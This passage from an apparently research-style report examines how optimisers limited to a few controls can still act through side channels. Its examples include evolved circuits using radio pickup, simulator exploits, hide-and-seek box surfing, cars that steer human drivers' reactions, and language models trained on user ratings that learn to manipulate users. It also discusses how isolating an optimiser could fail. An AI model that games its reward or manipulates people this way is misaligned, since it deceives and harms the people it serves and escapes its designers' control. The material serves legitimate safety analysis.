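Most of these plans are practically identical, since changing the brake force by one part in 256 for a tenth of a second makes no noticeable difference. The rest are still too many for anyone to inspect one at a time, but a search program doesn't have to. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) imagined looking for one particular atom among about 10⁷³, his rough count for the visible universe. At one question a second, with each answer ruling out half the remaining atoms, the search would take just over four minutes. Planners can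 rarely halve their options so neatly, but they do discard whole groups of plans at once.

Information theory does place limits on control, and Ashby proved one of the best known. He described a game in which one player, the source of disturbances, picks a row of a table. The other player, the regulator, looks at that choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome, which the regulator wants to keep as constant as possible. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column. With nine rows and three columns, even a perfect regulator will end up with at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. In general,

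V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator),

where V, the *variety*, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Where the surroundings absorb some disturbances unaided, as a tortoise's shell absorbs blows, *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term for buffering.

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how many different situations a restricted car can handle well, but not how bad the outcomes can be. The law also suggests a motive for side-channel strategies, although Ashby took the disturbances as given and did not draw this conclusion. If a car has too few responses to cope with everything other drivers might do, it can make its outcomes more predictable by reducing the variety of what they do, for example by blocking the road.

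Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller gains by looking. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy, which is roughly the number of bits it takes to specify the system's state. *Open-loop* control ignores the current state, while *closed-loop* control responds to measurements of it. Their result is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I.

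Here ΔH(closed) is the entropy a closed-loop controller removes, ΔH(open) is the most that open-loop control could remove, and I is the number of bits the controller gathers about the state. The paper's simplest example works like a coin under a cup, which the controller may turn over or leave alone. If the controller doesn't look, neither choice makes heads more likely than tails, but one look gives it one bit, which is enough to produce heads every time.

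A bit of information may also provide much less than a bit of control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer picks a random string of five bits and a player tries to guess it. If the guess is correct, the computer outputs five zeros. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The output has an entropy of 4.94 bits if the player makes the best possible blind guess, 4.85 if the player knows the first bit, and zero if the player knows all five.

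Touchette and Lloyd also studied chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow quickly. If every available action at least doubles the uncertainty at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), showed that a controller has perfect control only if noise has no influence on the final state once the initial state and the control action are fixed.

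All these results concern how narrowly a controller can confine the outcome, and they contain no term for how much the outcome matters. One of Ashby's exercises describes a ship whose officers can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and choose one of fifty rudder positions every second. Experience showed that this rate, about 6.3 bits per second, was normally enough to keep the ship safe, but it is also enough to steer the ship into a bridge. Ashby also applied his law to Hitler, whose control over Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". That may be a fair measure of how finely one person can regulate a country, but it leaves out the effects of his orders.

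A few bits of output can have large effects because other things amplify them. Ashby explained that an amplifier usually lets a small input control the flow from a large reservoir. A car's brake command controls more than a tonne of moving metal, and the car's movement affects everyone behind it. Ashby also pointed out that a regulator can build a second regulator with more capacity than its own. A system that outputs computer code could do this, but it is hard to see how a car could do it by steering and braking.

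Knowledge can also multiply the effect of an action. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. A sender who has to guess the password gets through so rarely that the average message carries about a billionth of a bit. A sender who knows it can transmit all million bits. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem still holds, because it concerns how far a controller narrows the outcome, while the password increases the number of outcomes the sender can choose between.

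A very tight limit on output can still provide real protection. A system that outputs a single bit, once, can choose between only two results, however capable it is. A car's controls, at 160 bits per second, allow far more choices than that.

### An optimiser that is part of its world

Counting bits assumes that the listed outputs are the system's only contact with the world. Demski and Garrabrant question this assumption in *Embedded Agency*, using two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He gets information only from the screen and acts only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game.

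Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and she has no well-defined list of inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of material as everything around her.

The best-known formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) instead assumes that the environment is a computation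 that runs the agent as one of its parts.

A driving planner considers only the effects included in its model, but the car that carries out the plan has other effects too. It blocks the view of the drivers behind it, its brake lights signal to them, and its tyres can throw mud onto its own cameras.

Demski and Garrabrant add that a large world may contain copies of their example agent, Emmy, and ask whether she should treat her decisions as controlling every robot that runs the same program. In a fleet of self-driving cars, a training algorithm that adjusts a shared policy changes the behaviour of every car at once, so a list of two action variables per car understates what the algorithm controls.

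A planner cannot exploit its own cameras or the rest of the fleet if its model leaves them out, although a learner trained on real roads might. Demski and Garrabrant present embedded agency as a set of unsolved problems and do not claim that every embedded system will misbehave. Their work shows that a safety argument about an agent like Alexei needs further support before it applies to a car.

### Chess on paper and chess in a room

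Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich* when its space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and people do not know enough about how it works to rule out particular outcomes. A domain may therefore be rich for people but not for a better searcher.

Tic-tac-toe is not rich as a purely logical game. Players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and people can learn to play perfectly. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, points out that even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. But it adds that every game and every computer is also part of the real world, which is far more complicated. Yudkowsky ranks tic-tac-toe in the real world as richer than chess or Go as logical games.

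He illustrates the difference with a game of chess between two players in a room. A player could choose moves that exploit the opponent's psychology, but could also annoy the opponent, offer a bribe, or swap pieces while nobody is looking. None of this appears in the rules of chess, but all of it could affect who wins.

Restricting the action variables rules out most of that list. A program that can output only legal moves cannot offer money or touch the pieces. It can still choose moves that confuse a particular opponent, and perhaps play slowly to make the opponent impatient. Similarly, a car that can only steer and brake cannot bribe other drivers, but it can intimidate, confuse or block them.

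Arbital notes that a system without superior intelligence can still surprise people with a strategy if it searches a part of the domain that they find hard to explore. In other cases, people might not recognise a strategy even if they saw it. Arbital's example is a person from the 11th century who sees a sketch of an air conditioner but cannot tell that it would cool a house, because they don't know the physics behind it.

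### Systems that can act only through their output

Some systems are almost entirely confined to their outputs. *Side-channels* considers an optimiser inside a pure mathematical function, a calculation whose result depends only on its inputs. The optimiser can influence the world through the function's output, and possibly through how long the calculation takes. It learns nothing about the world beyond what the inputs imply, because the function gives the same result wherever a computer evaluates it correctly.

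The essay's main example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself. Its training includes the rules of Go but no facts about human psychology or biology, which may explain why people readily believe that even an extremely strong Go program is harmless.

This protection requires designers to choose the inputs carefully and make the computer run deterministically. According to the essay, designers probably won't do either by default. Commenters objected that hardware makes errors and that small details of a calculation can give clues about the machine running it. The author replied that memory errors are too rare and too random to be useful, citing a rate of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours and a total of one to three million device-hours to train the language model GPT-3. Even the highest figures imply an average of only 0.06 faults during the training run.

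This kind of isolation blocks incoming information more reliably than outgoing information. The essay accepts that computers give off physical traces of their work, which people nearby may be able to read. An isolated optimiser would produce those traces too, but it would have no information about who might be reading them or how to exploit that. The essay also warns that the official output's influence on its readers may be hard to notice or contain.

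Yudkowsky also describes an arrangement that might be narrow enough. A system looks for proofs of theorems people have chosen beforehand, and a simple checker reports only whether each proof is valid. The sceptic in his imagined dialogue agrees that this might work but thinks it would do little to protect the world from other AI systems. Letting the system also suggest which theorems to prove would make it more useful, but would again give it a rich channel for influencing people.

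A self-driving car cannot be isolated in this way while it drives, because it takes in live images of streets and people and its outputs move a heavy vehicle among them.

### Is almost every real domain rich?

Yudkowsky proposes that almost all real-world problems are in rich domains, or might be as far as anyone knows, because most real things affect many others. He supports this with examples such as the chess one. To make "almost all" more definite, he suggests assuming at least a one-in-three chance that people cannot anticipate a superintelligence's strategies, unless its options are as limited as the theorem-prover's. He does not derive that figure, so it is better understood as a rule of caution than as an estimate.

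Even if a control has many effects, it takes a further argument to show that many of them are usable. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the Moon, but as Yudkowsky concedes, this doesn't seem to give anyone useful control over the Moon. Ashby thought that the world mostly consists of parts that do not affect one another. Turning a page doesn't change the lights or move the table, and he argued that no organised life could survive if everything affected everything else.

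Ashby's observation describes what usually happens, but an optimiser searches for exceptions and may need only one. For example, evolutionary searches have produced electronic circuits that relied on physical effects their designers had not considered. These cases show that some domains contain ways to produce effects that designers did not anticipate, but judging by the theorem-prover and the plotter, others seem to have few or none.

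A rich domain also doesn't guarantee that a winning strategy exists. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a chess player a hundred times more intelligent than any human, who starts with only a king and pawns. An ordinary player with a full set of pieces would still win. According to the essay, conquering the world is a similar problem, because humanity has far more resources and chaotic systems can't be predicted far ahead.

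A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* disputes the argument from chaos, on the grounds that controlling an outcome does not always require predicting it far ahead. Skilled pinball players cannot predict the ball's path for long, but they keep it in places where they can still control it and avoid the chaotic ones.

The argument about resources is stronger, but it applies mainly to very ambitious goals, and a side-channel strategy for a car only has to improve the car's score. The case against the restricted car holds whether or not almost every domain is rich, because people on the road react to how a car moves and nobody has a complete list of their reactions.

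## Experiments in which search used physical effects nobody had listed

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex began using computer programs to design electronic circuits by trial and error. The programs could set only a fixed list of switches, and instruments scored each circuit by measuring its output. Some of the circuits worked through physical effects nobody had planned for, including radio waves from computers in the same room.

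### A tone detector without a clock

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an early experiment of this kind. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit depends on the settings loaded into its memory. He used a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 cells. Eighteen bits determined what each cell did with its inputs and what it passed to its neighbours, so a complete design was a string of 1,800 bits. These bits were the search's action variables. They allow about 10⁵⁴² designs, and since none could damage the chip, Thompson let the search try any of them.

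The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or a resistor and capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses each cell in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It started with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each string into the chip and fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

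fitness = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|,

so a circuit scored well if its average output differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program bred the other 49 from the current strings, favouring those with high scores, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each. One test took five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

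The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, which corrects for a quirk of the integrator. When Thompson set them equal, the quirk slightly raised the scores of circuits that simply joined the input to the output, and the search got stuck on those circuits and failed.

By generation 220 the best circuit was more or less copying its input. It then produced waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 its output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. The chip's makers designed its cells to switch cleanly between 0 and 1, but each cell is physically a group of amplifying transistors, and the search kept any behaviour of those transistors that raised the score.

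### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson then tried to find out which of the hundred cells the circuit needed. He first traced every path that led to the output, and these paths included only about half of the circuit. Next, a program *clamped* randomly chosen cells one at a time, fixing each cell's output at a constant 0 or 1, and left each clamp in place unless the score fell. Some effects were too small for this test to detect, so Thompson also watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. This left 32 cells that he could not clamp without making the circuit worse.

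Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. Clamping one of those in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Clamping another badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used that cell's output. These cells must have influenced the rest by some means other than the normal wires between cells. Thompson suggested the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components but did not determine which.

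Later accounts are more definite than Thompson's. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, name electromagnetic coupling as the cause. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, writes that the circuit failed on another chip or another area of the same chip. Thompson found a smaller effect. When he moved the final population to a different region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, while another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, the search recovered perfect performance.

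### A radio made from transistors and circuit board

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The search could use ten transistors but no capacitors, which normally supply the timing. It worked by setting about 1,500 switches on a board Layzell had designed, and he put the number of possible circuits at 10⁴²⁰.

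A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so in early trials that rewarded only oscillation the search had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise. For a circuit with average strength a and average frequency f, the score was

- a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz
- a, if f is 60 Hz or below

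Here f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds. Their ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards being close to the target. The constant k comes from the measuring equipment and makes a steady 25 kHz wave worth 3 volts. The researchers set the 60 Hz threshold to exclude mains hum, which is at 50 Hz in Britain, so they had foreseen and blocked one signal that might leak in from outside.

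Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly changing frequency. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and the signals happened to be stable enough over two milliseconds to score well. If both parts of the score are in volts, the strength of a 50-millivolt signal contributed only 0.05, so nearly all of a high score must have come from the frequency readings.

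Nobody had supplied the aerial a radio needs, so the circuits used the copper tracks of the printed circuit board as an aerial, connected to an open switch. The open switch let almost no current through (its resistance to the signal was at least 100 million ohms), so even very faint signals on the tracks could affect the transistors. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed up when someone held a hand near the board, and fell again if that person was earthed.

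Other circuits depended on the equipment around them. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to 0 volts and stopped working when he unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. Reloading the design made the circuit work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only this order produced.

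### What a simulation leaves out

Bird and Layzell also simulated the successful oscillators. They included all the parasitic capacitance (unintended storage of charge in wires and components) they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. They never established why, but thought the switches almost certainly played an important part. These switches are made of semiconductors and have some capacitance of their own, and the researchers could measure only their terminals, not the circuitry inside. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%, so the circuits depended on more than their wiring diagram. Layzell had already warned that standard circuit simulators are designed for conventional uses of transistors, while evolved circuits often use them in other ways.

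Once Layzell knew that the oscilloscope mattered, he added a resistance to the simulation to represent it, and the simulated circuit worked. So a simulation can reproduce this kind of effect, but only after somebody has thought of including it. Bird, Layzell and colleagues generalize this argument in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. Whoever writes a simulation has to specify how each part of the surroundings affects each sensor, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the calculation manageable. A search inside the simulation can combine the specified interactions in surprising ways but cannot add a new one, so it cannot produce a radio if the simulation leaves out radio waves.

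Both searches used a genetic algorithm, which changes some bits in each string, scores the results and keeps the better strings. It has no world model and no understanding of electronics. A search can find a side-channel strategy only if the strategy's effect shows up in a world model or in the evaluation signal. Here the evaluation signal was enough, because it came from a voltage measured on a physical circuit in a real room.

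This supports the advice of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to train the self-driving car in a simulator. A planner that scores its options with a model is like the simulated oscillators, while a learner scored on real roads is like the radio circuits. Even if the learner's designers have fixed the list of action variables perfectly, they may still not know what its score depends on.

### Faults that exist only in the simulator

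A search may also exploit errors in a simulator, and Lehman and colleagues collected many examples of this. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft after they land on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied a force so large that its stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that calculated movement in steps, using a simple method that became inaccurate for fast motion. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the accumulated errors pushed them along.

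Fixing such faults one at a time can take a while. Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their model, the program found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

The simulator can also be a trained neural network. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a player inside a network that had learned to imitate the video game *Doom*. In some attempts, the player moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting a fireball. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy will usually fail in the actual game, because it relies on situations the network predicts wrongly.

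These strategies stop working outside the simulator, so they cannot give a car secret influence over real traffic. They can still be dangerous. Feldt's brakes had a perfect score for safety, but in a real landing they would have applied an enormous force to the aircraft.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-measured example is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simulated players by reinforcement learning. Each player could only move, grab an object, or lock an object in place. The hiders scored 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. Players earned no points for using the boxes and ramps around them. The hiders had a head start, during which nobody scored.

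| Total games played | What the players had learned |
| --- | --- |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, but the seekers learned to surf on boxes. A seeker brings a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp onto the box, grabs the box and moves. In the simulator, the move action pushes a player along even when the player is not touching the ground, so the box travels with the seeker on top. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. In OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *emergent tool use*, the researchers said they "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies.

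Surfing took about three and a half times as many games to appear as locking the ramps. A test of the players after 200 million games would have found no sign of it, even though the three available actions and the rules were the same. Dharna and colleagues describe two more exploits. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. Later, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeated a version of the game with a pretrained agent, which reached similar strategies without learning everything from scratch.

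### Taking a control away

In some experiments, search recovered an ability after researchers removed direct control of it. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. Researchers disabled the gripper so that the arm could not open or close it, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. The search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers open and lodged between them, which let the arm carry it.

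In another experiment, a bug had disabled the main motor of a simulated arm, so the arm couldn't use it to turn towards distant targets. Instead, it turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round. It reached the target by repeating this, although evolution took five times as long as usual to produce the behaviour. Both arms relied on ordinary mechanics, not on faults in a simulator. They are closer to the two-wheeled robot that shuffles sideways than to the radio, and they show that removing an action variable doesn't necessarily remove the ability it provided.

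A third case involved a program that could output only moves in a game. In a 1997 student competition, programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. The move was a permitted output, but it won through its effect on the opponents' computers rather than by making five in a row. This is a small example of why Yudkowsky regards even simple games as part of a rich domain when real machines play them.

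### How far the evidence reaches

These experiments don't show how often such strategies occur. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, and researchers rarely write up searches that work as intended. Even in the radio experiment, half of the runs produced real oscillators.

The effects were also small and local. The radio circuits picked up a signal from nearby computers but did not affect those computers, and the only result was a higher score in a laboratory. A car that blocks the road is more serious because it affects its surroundings. The experiments support the weaker claim that a permitted setting can affect the score through a route nobody has listed, and that a blind search can find that route.

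Bird and Layzell thought their radio depended on three conditions: the device was in the physical world, its parts had no fixed roles, and those parts were sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. An ordinary car doesn't meet the second condition, because engineers design its brakes and steering to do one job each and to behave predictably. Braking software is therefore unlikely to discover an odd electrical effect inside the car. But other people on the road meet the second and third conditions, since they have no fixed roles and react to many things.

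Engineers have recently returned to scoring circuits on real hardware. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) provides an open-source platform for such experiments. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeats Thompson's tone detector experiment on a current chip, loading over 130 times as many designs per second as previous approaches. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024), testing on the chip cuts search time from years to hours or days. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of computing with physical materials, describes learning inside the device as the most ambitious approach because it closes the gap between the model of the device and the device itself. Learning this way also exposes the search to physical effects that the model would have left out.

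The fragility of the early circuits is less reassuring than it looks, because it came partly from narrow testing. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range that the chip had experienced during the search, but began to make errors outside it, at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. He proposed testing every design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that designs would score well only by using effects common to all of them. Similarly, training a car in many cities would eliminate tricks that depend on one junction or one faulty camera, but not those that depend on drivers braking for an obstacle, because drivers do that everywhere.

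## How a system limited to driving or to producing text can work through people

A self-driving car has no action variable called "other driver". But what other drivers do is part of the state, and it depends partly on how the car moves. Let a stand for the car's steering and acceleration, h for another driver's, and R for the car's reward. A small change in a then alters the reward by

dR/da = ∂R/∂a + (∂R/∂h) × (dh/da).

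The first term is the effect of the car's own movement. The second is the effect through the other person, which is the size of their reaction multiplied by how much that reaction matters to the car's score. Restricting the action variables limits a but doesn't make the second term zero. A planner whose world model holds other cars' paths fixed leaves this term out, while one that predicts reactions will favour the permitted movements that produce the most useful reactions.

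### Planning through another driver's reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that uses this second term on purpose. They argued that self-driving cars were defensive and hard to read because they only tried to stay out of people's way. Their planner solves one optimisation inside another:

- h*(a) is the response that maximises the other driver's reward, given the car's plan a.
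- a* is the plan that maximises the car's own reward, given that the other driver will respond with h*(a).

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) sets out the method in full. It models the other driver's reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed, heading, lane position and closeness to other cars. The researchers recorded one person driving in a simulator and estimated the weights with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. The planner assumes that the other driver can foresee the car's next few moves and responds in whatever way maximises their own reward. Sadigh concedes that this assumption would fail against an adversary but expects it to be good enough for everyday traffic.

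In a simplified example, a person wants to drive at 30 m/s and to match the speed of the car in front, and cares equally about both. If the penalties are the squares of the two differences, the person's best speed is halfway between 30 m/s and the speed of the car in front. When that car slows to 20 m/s, the person slows to 25. A planner controlling the front car can therefore use its brake to slow the person behind, by half as much as it slows the car. Sadigh's planner calculates the same kind of ratio for its more complicated reward function.

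The researchers then added a term to the car's reward function that favored a particular effect on the other driver. Ten licensed drivers tested the resulting behavior in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

| What the added term rewarded | What the car did | How people responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slow human driver | Merged in front | They drove more slowly, F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
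| A human driver further left, or further right | Straddled two lanes | They moved to the intended side, F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| A human driver who crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | More of them went first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

These statistics make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the effects. People moved in the intended direction but didn't match the simulated driver exactly. The experiment also used a simple simulator with one human driver at a time, which Sadigh calls a serious limitation.

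The researchers wanted all three effects and wrote them into the reward, and the search found the manoeuvres that produced them. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out that the first effect was written into the reward, and prefers rewards that describe each driver's own goals. Because the effects were intended, the three manoeuvres are not side-channel strategies by this report's definition, but they show that a car's ordinary controls are enough to influence how people move.

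A car with an ordinary objective can end up doing something similar. Sadigh and colleagues' planner also merged in front of people just to reach its goal faster. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the person as a moving obstacle changes lanes behind them, while a car that predicts the person's reactions merges ahead, relying on them to brake. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which uses the same nested method, notes that optimising the car's own reward can "implicitly manipulate" the human driver.

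Merging ahead is safe only if the other driver brakes, and a driver looking at a phone may not. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) added a reward for reducing the car's uncertainty about the other driver, and the car began to probe people, for instance by inching forward at a junction. Sadigh's thesis also describes the car nudging into the next lane, or braking slightly in front of someone, to learn whether they were paying attention. The added reward gives the car a second reason to provoke reactions, since it can learn about drivers from them.

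Automation can also change how people treat each other even when no planner intends it. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023), 150 pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a game that required them to coordinate. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way. Automatic steering stopped them from developing any reciprocity, and the effect lasted after the researchers switched the assistance off. Nothing in the experiment rewarded the assistance system for changing people's behavior, so these changes were a by-product, like the trouble Waymo's cars caused on the driveway.

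### Cars that gain from a traffic jam

A car can also benefit from other people's behaviour without predicting what any one person will do. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) considers whether a driverless car should pay to park while its owner is at work, look for a free space further out, go home, or cruise until the owner needs it. Cruising costs less per hour at lower speeds, so it is cheapest in heavy traffic, which the cruising cars can create themselves if there are many of them.

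Millard-Ball tested this in a traffic simulation of downtown San Francisco. At each junction, a cruising car turned into the street where traffic was slowest, with exceptions that kept it out of complete gridlock. The cars did not communicate. With 4,000 cars cruising, their speed fell below 2 km/h. That number is less than 15% of the cars that need parking there at the busiest time. When the cars turned at random instead, they went about 5 km/h faster. When Millard-Ball removed the rule against entering gridlocked streets, speeds fell below 0.5 km/h.

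An electric car costs $0.48 an hour to run at 2 km/h, while drivers who pay for parking downtown pay an average of $2.94 an hour. Millard-Ball assigned each of about 86,000 daily trips to its cheapest option, which at 2 km/h was cruising (driving around instead of parking) for 40% of them. At 14 km/h, the measured average speed on the main streets in the afternoon peak, cruising would cost $1.98 an hour and be the cheapest option for only 6%. Most of the cars that cruise would therefore do so only because slow traffic makes it cheap.

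He also estimated that vehicle travel to, from and within the area would rise by 106%, mostly because nearly free parking would encourage more people to drive. The jam has little effect on that figure. If cruising stayed expensive, travel would rise by 112%, because many of the cars would drive to distant free spaces instead.

In a UC Santa Cruz (2019) press release, Millard-Ball said that driverless cars "will have every incentive to create havoc". His paper more cautiously presents the analysis as an illustration rather than a prediction. It assumes that people mostly own their cars, and that parking prices and city rules stay as they are. The simulation includes no traffic except the cruising cars, so its speeds are, if anything, too high. The study shows that the incentive exists and that a simple rule is enough to act on it. Its main limitation as evidence about the restricted car is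 that Millard-Ball wrote the rule "take the slowest street" himself, so it does not show that an optimiser would discover the strategy.

A planner with a six-second horizon would never join a traffic jam to avoid parking charges, because those charges build up over hours. Software that decides where an empty car should wait has to take them into account, and it could join the jam using the controls it already has. Millard-Ball mentions that a cruising car could slow down by leaving large gaps and showing "exaggerated courtesy" to pedestrians and cyclists.

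He proposes charging for time spent on the road. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs $0.48, a charge of $3.52 an hour removes the advantage of cruising. A charge per kilometre alone would make matters worse, because the cheapest response would be to drive even more slowly.

### Changing the audience instead of predicting it

Some systems control only what they show people. A news recommender, for example, chooses an article and scores a point if it correctly predicts what the reader will click. It can score better by learning what readers like or by making readers easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learner does the second. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes.

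They distinguish three things that people might call "having an incentive". An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. A recommender may therefore go for years without acting to change its readers only because its training method hides the incentive to do so.

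One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is

(1 if it cooperated last time) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½.

Defecting always gives ½ more reward at the current step, but a learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set their learners to count only the current reward, so a learner that behaves as intended should defect. A learner that cooperates is giving up immediate reward to improve its future circumstances, which the designers wanted to rule out.

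Simple learners almost always defected. Many cooperated, particularly in large populations, when population-based training was added. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The reward and the available actions stayed the same, but a learner that happens to cooperate creates good conditions for itself, scores well and gets copied. Even without this extra training loop, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action.

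The researchers also built a toy news recommender and simulated its readers. Showing readers a topic always increased their interest in it, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less, so some change in the audience was inevitable. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. This extra change appeared only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. Below that level, there was less change with population-based training than with ordinary training, so it would have looked safer in a test on weak recommenders.

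Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its own influence. This worked well in the simple tests, with a few exceptions, but not in the news recommender.

Selecting driving software by its longer-term results weakens the protection that a short planning horizon seems to offer for the restricted car. Suppose a company tries several versions of its software in a city each month and keeps the one with the fewest delays. Each version may plan only six seconds ahead, but the company is selecting on a month of results. If one version happens to teach local people to keep clear of the car, the company will tend to keep that version, even if nobody there knows why it had fewer delays.

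### Text that earns a thumbs-up

A chatbot's main output is text, and some companies train chatbots on the ratings that users give. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this does to a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations and trained it again. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

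- In therapy-style conversations, users described a temptation such as drug use and liked replies that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage them.
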